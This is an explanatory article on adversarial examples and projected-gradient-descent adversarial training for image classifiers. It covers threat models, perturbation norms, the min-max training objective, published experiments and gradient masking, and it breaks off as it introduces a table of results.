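# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and its extension to attacks that change only a few pixels

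## Adversarial examples and how an attacker's limits are defined

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to withstand inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. The model is usually an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. During training, an attack keeps altering the training pictures, and the model learns to classify the altered versions correctly. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps that each raise the model's error and corrects the alteration after each step to keep it within a fixed limit. Most research on adversarial training concerns faint changes spread over the whole picture. A smaller and newer line of work concerns attackers who can change only a few pixels but can give those pixels any colour, and much of the technique developed for faint changes has to be redesigned for that case.

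### What a classifier computes

A classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three per pixel, which give the strengths of the pixel's red, green and blue channels. Digital images often use 8 bits per channel, which gives 256 levels, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. The smallest possible step is then 1/255, or about 0.004. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and x stands for the whole list.

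The classifier uses x and its weights θ (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to compute one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier outputs "cat". The loss L(θ, x, y) is a single number that measures how wrong the prediction is when the correct class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck.

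Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). It is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the picture, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An attacker who has this list can leave the weights alone and change the picture in the direction that raises the loss.

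### The first reports

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a model misclassifies it. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make a network output a wrong class of their choosing while keeping every value of the altered picture between 0 and 1. They could solve this only approximately, but their solutions still fooled AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time. It classified every altered picture that they printed as "ostrich", and the average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065, which is less than two levels on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

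Random noise is much less effective at causing errors. On handwritten digits, the same researchers drove a small network to zero accuracy with distortions of about 0.06, while noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left 51 percent of them correctly classified. Examples made for one network also fooled others, at rates from 2 to 87 percent depending on the pair of models. Security researchers had developed similar attacks. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first came out in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

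Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the large effect of such small changes to networks behaving in a largely linear way. For a linear score w·x with n weights of average size m, if no input value may move by more than ε, the most damaging change moves every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This shifts the score by εmn, so the same ε allows a larger shift in larger images. With weights of size 0.01, a limit of 8/255 and 3,072 values, the shift is about 0.96. Random steps of ±ε would mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.017.

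For a real network Goodfellow and colleagues put the input gradient in the place of w and took a single step, ε times the sign of the gradient. With ε at 0.25 this fast gradient sign method raised the error of a shallow classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9 percent. (A limit of 0.25 would be enormous for a photograph. They defended it on the ground that these digits are essentially ink or no ink, so that people can still read them.)

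The linear account has not settled what causes adversarial examples. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation. They sampled the inputs that a standard network assigns to a given class with over 90 percent confidence. The set of these inputs had a dimension of about 3,060 in a space of 3,072 dimensions, while natural photographs of one class had a dimension of roughly 10 by the same measure. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every image, whatever the image shows. Across 18 networks, resistance to attack rose as the dimension of this set fell, which fits the hypothesis but does not show which causes the other.

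Newer kinds of model are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to alter the images given to LLaVA 1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two openly available models that answer questions about images. Both models answered less accurately as a result.

### The threat model

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, which states the attacks the claim covers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

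An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the standard definitions. If C(x′) is the class that the model outputs for the altered picture x′, and y is the correct class, then an untargeted attack aims for C(x′) ≠ y, and a targeted attack aims for C(x′) = y*, where y* is a class that the attacker picked. Every successful targeted attack also meets the untargeted goal, so resistance to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim. In some applications, mainly one direction of error matters. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious files that pass as harmless than about harmless files flagged as malicious.

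A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and can only query the model, which may return the full set of probabilities or only the top class. Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming a white-box attacker, following a long-standing principle in cryptography that a defence should hold even if the enemy knows how it works. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that full knowledge permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. In principle, a model that survives every white-box attack also survives every black-box one, but testers run both kinds because attacks that rely on a model's gradients can fail when those gradients are misleading.

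The threat model here limits how far an attacker may change a picture. The altered picture is x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the change. The perturbation budget is the set of all δ that the threat model allows, and every value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1. This framework does not cover attackers who tamper with the model's weights or poison its training data.

Stating the threat model in advance makes a defence's claim falsifiable, and it also limits what counts as breaking the defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that if a defence's designers claim it resists changes up to a certain size by one measure, an attacker who beats it with a different kind of change has learned something useful but has not broken it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that attack success rates are meaningless without a threat model and cannot be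 compared across different ones.

### Four measures of a change

Most work on image classifiers sets the budget with a formula that reduces δ to one number. Four are in common use:

- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value anywhere in δ.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squares, or ordinary length.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute values.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels at which δ is not zero.

ℓ1 and ℓ2 are cases of the general norm (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p equal to 1 and 2, and ℓ∞ is what that formula approaches as p grows without bound. ℓ0 is a count and not, strictly, a norm, since doubling δ leaves it unchanged. On a colour picture one also has to decide what to count. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, count a pixel once if any of its channels changes. The size of a budget goes by ε for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, and by k for a number of pixels.

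A small case makes the differences plain. Take a grey picture of 3 by 3 pixels with rows (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.6), and let an attacker add a δ with rows (0, 0.1, 0), (−0.2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2). The largest absolute change is 0.2, so ℓ∞ = 0.2. The absolute changes add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is ℓ1. Their squares add up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, whose root gives ℓ2 = 0.3. Three pixels differ, so ℓ0 = 3. Here is the same δ beside two others that have exactly the same ℓ2 length:

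| Change to the 3-by-3 picture | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three pixels, by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| All nine pixels, by 0.1 each | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9 |
| The centre pixel alone, by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

An ℓ2 limit of 0.3 allows all of them. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows only the even brightening, and a limit of one pixel allows only the single bright dot. ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits are associated with dense perturbations, which make small changes over most of the image. An ℓ0 limit produces sparse perturbations, which change at most k pixels, each to any valid value. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first ten years, divides attacks on images into dense and sparse ones. Perturbations under an ℓ1 limit are usually fairly sparse, but Zhong and Liu point out that nothing guarantees this. The midpoint between two changes allowed by an ℓ0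 limit can break the limit, which makes it hard for gradient methods to handle.

Habit has a large influence on which of these measures researchers use. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tried values of p from 1 to 2 and found that values between 1.3 and 1.5, which few researchers use, gave the best compromise between sparse and smooth changes.

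### The datasets and the customary budgets

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, and the collection is split into 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The competition version of ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and networks commonly take them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values each. ImageNet-100 is a subset with 100 of those categories.

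*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, fixed the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. The usual ℓ1 budget is 12, which *Mind the box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) used for both training and testing. Zhong and Liu test sparse attacks at 20 pixels, with 10 and 15 as milder settings.

| Budget on CIFAR-10 | What the attacker may do |
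| --- | --- |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Move each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 of the 255 levels |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Move every value by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by half its range |
| ℓ1, 12 | Move every value by about 1 level, or turn 4 pixels from black to white |
| ℓ0, 20 pixels | Give 20 of the 1,024 pixels any colour |

These budgets limit different kinds of change. A change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Turning 20 pixels from black to white gives an ℓ1 total of 60, five times the ℓ1 budget, and exceeds the ℓ∞ limit by a factor of about thirty. A model can therefore do well under one budget and badly under another. Budgets also differ for larger pictures. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet, and Zhong and Liu allow changes to 200 pixels on ImageNet-100, which is 0.4 percent of a 224 by 224 picture.

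### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every δ in the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the budget always includes leaving the image unchanged. Salvatore and colleagues report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training has 94.78 percent clean accuracy and 0 percent robust accuracy at 8/255.

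Nobody can try every δ. At 8/255, each value has up to 17 possible levels, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time) even for networks with a single layer. Testers instead run attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 4,000 of those. The measured robust accuracy is then 50 percent. The 4,000 failures are certain, because the tester has the altered image that causes each one, but a better attack may also succeed on some of the remaining 5,000. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

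Testing with a weak attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. Zhong and Liu took a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained against ℓ∞ attacks and tested it against attacks limited to 20 pixels. Its robust accuracy was 52.6 percent under SparseFool, 25.2 percent under a version of PGD adapted to change few pixels, and 5.3 percent under an ensemble of stronger attacks. In practice, "robust accuracy" means accuracy under the strongest attack tried, so its reliability depends on how strong that attack is. Certification methods instead prove that no δ in the budget can succeed on a given image, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left these methods out of RobustBench because the lower bounds often fall far below the true value.

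### What a norm limit leaves out

All of these measures compare two images value by value at each position, which is not how people compare them. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes nearly every value by the full range, though a viewer would hardly notice. Slight rotations and blur have a milder version of this effect, leaving the subject obvious but exceeding the attacker's limit. Researchers have built separate threat models for spatial distortion and for colour shifts. RobustBench also has a separate leaderboard for common corruptions, which involve no attacker and are scored by averaging over types of corruption.

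A norm limit can also be too loose and allow changes that alter what the picture shows. Researchers usually choose limits on the assumption that no change within them alters the true class. That assumption seems safe for a photograph at 8/255, but it is less safe for sparse changes to simple images. A few inked pixels can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7, and a model that then changes its answer is right to do so. Zhong and Liu acknowledge that people can see sparse changes, but they argue that these changes are worth studying because they occur physically, as broken pixels on LED screens or stickers on road signs.

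Carlini and colleagues call the norm-limited threat model "highly limited" but still recommend working on it. They argue that a model that fails against small, precisely defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who face fewer restrictions, though resisting small changes does not guarantee that it will resist those attackers. They offer no proof of this judgement, but it is reasonable, and it implies that high robust accuracy is necessary for security but far from sufficient.

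## How to train a classifier against PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average small after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one objective and built the standard method on it:

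min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the perturbation budget and E is the average over pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximisation attacks the network while its weights stay fixed, and the outer minimisation trains the network. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939.

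The objective covers every change in S, not only those that known attacks produce. If the inner maximum for a picture is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has more than half of the probability under every change within the budget, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that picture. This guarantee requires the true maximum, which an attack may not find.

### The attack and the weight update, step by step

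For a small change δ, the loss is close to its first-order expansion:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ, where g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The attacker cannot change the first term, so it maximizes g·δ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best choice is δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), the fast gradient sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues, which raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Under an ℓ2 limit, g·δ is largest when δ points along g and has length ε, so the best choice is δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₂. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) presents both steps as approximate solutions of the inner problem and PGD as the multi-step version of each.

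The expansion is only accurate near the point where the attacker computed the gradient. PGD therefore takes short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. For a batch of training pictures and an ℓ∞ limit, the whole procedure is:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every value of each picture, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current altered picture and move every value by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
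3. Project the result back into the allowed set: return any value that is more than ε from the original to the ε limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 to that bound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the loss on the altered pictures with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it, as in ordinary training.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. For an ℓ2 limit, the step is α·g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient ∇ₓL, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer. The altered pictures are not reused after the weight update. The next time the same originals are used, the attack starts again from scratch because the weights have changed.

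### An example with two features

For example, a linear classifier with weights (2, −1) predicts "positive" when the score 2x₁ − x₂ is above zero. The input is (0.50, 0.50), its true class is positive, and its score is 0.5. For a positive example with score s, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.474 here. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is about (−0.76, 0.38), so the loss rises if the first feature goes down and the second goes up. This example uses an ε of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04, and omits the random start.

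| Step | Before projection | After projection | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.54) | (0.46, 0.54) | 0.38 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.58) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.26 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.62) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.20 |

The third step overshoots the limit, and the projection brings both features back to it. Further steps leave them there. The score has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 and the loss has risen to 0.598, but the attack fails because the score is still positive. The first-order expansion of the score is exact for a linear model, so no attack with this ε could lower the score by more than 0.3, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker would need an ε above 0.167 to change the answer.

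The weight update uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked input, which is about (−0.18, −0.27). With a learning rate of 1, which is much too large in practice but easy to follow, the new weights are (2.18, −0.73). The sum of their absolute values falls from 3 to 2.91, so the attacker can lower the score by slightly less than before, and the score under the worst attack rises from 0.2 to 0.43. The same update computed at the unaltered input would give (2.19, −0.81). That also raises the score, but the absolute weights still add up to 3, so the attacker can still lower the score by 0.3.

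### Why the gradient at the attacked picture serves for training

Changing the weights affects the worst-case loss by changing both the loss at the current attack and which attack is best. Step 5 ignores the change in the best attack. John Danskin's theorem from the 1960s on the derivative of a maximum justifies this. If δ* is the only maximiser, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. Intuitively, slightly shifting an attack that is already the best available adds almost nothing to the loss.

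The theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the weights. Real networks violate this assumption because they use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Mądry and colleagues argue that the resulting kinks in the loss occupy no volume in the space of weights, so training will practically never land on one.

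Danskin's theorem also assumes that the attack has found the true maximum, but PGD is guaranteed to find at best a local one. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) therefore acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply". *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the inner maximization can send the weight update in a misleading direction, and adds that people usually stop the attack early anyway. Mądry and colleagues propose treating the region around a local maximum as a smaller budget in which that maximum is global. Their argument then shows that training makes progress against that one adversarial example, but not necessarily against the whole budget.

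Mądry and colleagues inferred from the theorem that a weight update against any attack that maximises the loss will lower the worst-case loss, even when several attacks tie. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. Cevher's slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, give a counterexample with one weight w, an attacker who picks δ between −1 and 1, and the loss wδ. The worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0, every δ ties with a loss of zero. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and training moves w to, say, −0.1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises from zero to 0.1. The faulty proof established that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at w = 0 it rises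 in both directions.

Near ties between attacks can cause the same problem as exact ties. Cevher, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, also reports that PGD runs from different starting points on the same picture end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses. When several attacks nearly tie, the theorem may formally hold, but only for weight updates too small to be useful, because a normal-sized update against one attack can strengthen another. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example per input.

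Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction. It takes several adversarial examples for each picture, computes the weight gradient for each, and finds the weighted average of these gradients with the smallest length. A small step against that average lowers the loss on all the examples. In the counterexample, the gradients 1 and −1 average to zero, so the weight correctly stays where it is. On CIFAR-10, the remedy made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales signals using statistics of the current batch). Plain PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

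Results on convergence are similarly mixed. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that even with a linear classifier, an attacker and a trainer who alternate best responses may never converge, although the game has a unique and robust equilibrium. Training in practice takes small steps rather than full best responses, so the proof does not directly apply to it. Mianjy and Arora (2023) proved that the inner PGD attack converges, but only for two-layer networks and when the attack maximises a different loss. For the deep networks used in practice, the evidence for the method is experimental.

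### The original experiments

Mądry and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters (small patterns of weights that slide across the picture), followed by a layer of 1,024 units. They trained it at ε = 0.3 with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. With ordinary training, the same network had 99.2 percent clean accuracy but only 6.4 percent accuracy under the one-step sign attack. After PGD training, it had 98.8 percent clean accuracy and 93.2 percent under a 40-step attack from one random start. Accuracy fell to 89.3 percent in their hardest test, which used 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

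This network was small enough for the researchers to inspect. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer made three copies of the image and set everything below a certain brightness to zero, which erased faint changes to dark pixels. The network had learned this thresholding during training. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand and skipped the adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. Thresholding suits digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but it would destroy much of the content of a photograph. That may be part of why the MNIST results are so much better than those for CIFAR-10.

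For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet, a common type of image network, and a version with layers ten times as wide. Training used ε = 8/255 and 7 steps of 2/255, and the test attack in this table used 20 steps:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, ordinary training | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Simple, PGD training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 3.5% |
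| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Attackers without access to the weights did worse. The wide network's accuracy was 64.2 percent on adversarial examples made using an independently trained copy, and 86.0 percent when the copy had received only ordinary training.

They also concluded from the experiments that robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification. A simple boundary can separate the training points, but a boundary that also stays outside an ε-sized box around every point has to bend much more. On MNIST they started with a network of 2 and 4 filters and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits from unaltered pictures, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every picture. As size increased, the loss on attacked examples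 fell. The CIFAR-10 table fits this conclusion less neatly, since the wide network was 7.9 points more accurate than the simple one on clean pictures but only 2.1 points more accurate under attack.

### Choosing the settings, and what they cost

The step size α and the number of steps have to be chosen together. From a random start, a pixel value may have to travel up to 2ε to reach the far side of its allowed range, which takes 2ε/α steps. On CIFAR-10 that distance is 16 levels, and the original 7 steps of 2 levels cover 14. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) uses the now common 10 steps of 2/255, which is enough to cross the range from any start. Much larger steps would keep jumping between the limits and miss maxima in the interior, and much smaller ones would waste computation. Testing can use a longer attack than training, and should. The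 wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 50.0 percent under the 7-step attack it had trained on and 45.8 percent under 20 steps.

Restarting PGD from several random points makes a test stricter, because an image counts as a failure if any run succeeds. On MNIST, increasing the number of starts from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy under the 40-step attack from 93.2 to 90.4 percent. Mądry and colleagues note that restarts help little in training, because each image already gets a new random start every time it is used.

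The choice of ε comes from the threat model, and it has a ceiling. An attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could get right. Below that ceiling, training at too small an ε gives little protection at a larger one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the MNIST format, with a loss that was half clean and half adversarial:

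| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

In this case doubling the training ε cost 1.6 points of clean accuracy and bought 60 points of robustness at the larger budget.

Each attack step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the input gradient. The weight update needs one more of each. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training: 8 times with the original CIFAR-10 settings, 11 times with the settings that are now common, and 41 times for the MNIST network. Training on one-step attacks would take only about twice as much, but the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained that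 way had 0.0 percent accuracy under PGD.

Ye and colleagues tried to save time by attacking only a quarter of each batch, favouring images on which the correct class scored only slightly higher than the closest wrong class. On CIFAR-10, their network kept 40.3 percent accuracy under a 40-step attack, compared with 38.0 percent for full PGD training. They describe the saving in time as nearly twofold, but they report 198.5 minutes against 255.6, a reduction of 22 percent. Counting forward and backward passes would predict a saving of more than half, so much of the running time must have gone to something other than attack steps. Their test attack may also have been weak, since a network with no adversarial training kept 11.6 percent accuracy under it, while other researchers report figures close to zero.

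### Whether PGD is a universal first-order attack

A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find much higher losses than PGD does, and that a network trained against PGD would therefore resist all of them. Their main evidence came from running PGD on five examples from each dataset, starting from 100,000 random points in the budget for each example and continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, but were much lower on the PGD-trained ones.

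The PGD runs did not all end at the same point. Their end points were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, and the directions from the original input to those end points were nearly at right angles to each other. Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The inner problem therefore appears to have many separate solutions of about equal quality. This is reassuring when only one solution is needed, but less so for the training theory, because Danskin's theorem is least useful when solutions are nearly tied.

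Restarting PGD cannot rule out higher maxima that it rarely reaches, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated ones might exist. Runs that end at similar losses can also differ in whether they fool the classifier, because some images are so close to the decision boundary that a slightly higher loss changes the predicted class. This is presumably how 20 starts could lower accuracy on MNIST by almost 3 percentage points.

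Durgule's study recorded all 20 steps of the attack for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss climbed at first and levelled off before the last step, as in the 2017 experiments, but the gradient did not always keep its direction. Durgule measured the cosine similarity of successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the first step it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. For the second network, a single long step along the first gradient would have been a poor guess, which is a good reason to recompute the gradient at each step.

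Durgule's main conclusion, that average loss curves do not measure robustness, has weaker support. It rests on two PGD-trained networks that had similar curves but robust accuracies of 8 and 68 percent. However, the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the networks' accuracies differ by barely 2 points, so similar curves are unsurprising. The results do show that robustness at one attack budget can be a very poor guide to robustness at twice that budget, though they come from a single small architecture and one easy dataset.

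The more serious problem with the universal claim is that PGD maximises cross-entropy, and a higher cross-entropy doesn't always bring the attacker closer to a wrong answer. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 on one altered version of a picture, and three other classes 0.20 each. The loss is 0.92, but the classifier is still right. If it gives the correct class 0.45 and one other class 0.55 on a second version, it is wrong, even though the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first version and fail. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) bases a general criticism of the min-max objective on this mismatch. In its alternative, the trainer still minimises cross-entropy, but the attacker takes each wrong class in turn and maximises its logit minus that of the correct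 class. The classifier is wrong whenever this difference is above zero.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, measured how much the choice of loss matters by changing only the loss that Auto-PGD maximises. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The alternatives to cross-entropy were based on the gap between the logits of the correct class and a rival class, divided by a measure of how spread out the logits are. The hybrid in the table starts with cross-entropy and then switches to the gap with the strongest rival, while the targeted attack works through several wrong classes one at a time.

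| Robust accuracy under Auto-PGD | Cross-entropy | Hybrid | Targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 70.28% | 67.44% | 67.29% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 44.06% | 38.94% | 38.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 at 128/255 | 84.45% | 83.65% | 83.63% |

On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, testing with cross-entropy alone would have overstated robustness by more than 5 points. All of these attacks are first-order and use the same kind of step and projection. The conjecture may therefore still hold literally, as a claim about how high the cross-entropy can go, but a network can survive PGD on that loss and still fail against another attack that uses gradients. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use no gradients. The better loss adds almost no running time. On the CIFAR-10 network in the first row, the hybrid took 275 seconds, compared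 with 272 for plain cross-entropy and 1,938 for the targeted attack.

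## Why PGD training became the standard defence

The form of adversarial training that needs the least computation alters each picture with a single step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) credit Goodfellow and colleagues with starting adversarial training in this form. A network trained this way classifies new FGSM examples well but can still fail completely under PGD.

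For example, suppose an attacker may change one pixel value by up to 8 levels in either direction. The loss is 0.3 at the original value, rises to 0.35 two levels up, then falls to 0.1 eight levels up. In the other direction, it first dips, then climbs to 2.0 eight levels down. The gradient at the original value points upwards, so FGSM moves the pixel eight levels up, where the loss is only 0.1, and the attack fails. PGD would get stuck two levels up if it started from the original value, but from many random starts it would reach the loss of 2.0.

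FGSM training lowers the loss only at the points FGSM reaches. Training can do this by bending the loss surface near each image, which leaves the network as vulnerable as before. PGD training became the standard defence largely because rival defences kept failing in a similar way once researchers attacked them properly.

### Gradient masking and how to diagnose it

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial examples exist. FGSM training produces it by accident. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, and identified three causes and a way around each.

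Some defences contain an operation that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become six ones and four zeros, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the real network forwards but replace the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example.

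Other defences change the picture at random, such as by resizing it, so a gradient computed for one random change is a poor guide to the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many random changes, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Some defences clean the picture in a long loop of computations, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use. The attacker can then use a simpler function, which has a usable gradient, to generate pictures that the loop would leave unchanged, and search only among those.

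Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
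- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

They caution that the list may not cover every case. Designers can also overlook a symptom in their own results. The designers of thermometer encoding reported that an adversarially trained version had 80 percent accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67 percent on adversarial examples made on a different network.

### The defences of one conference

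Athalye and colleagues tested these ideas on defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The table gives some of the results, with PGD training for comparison.

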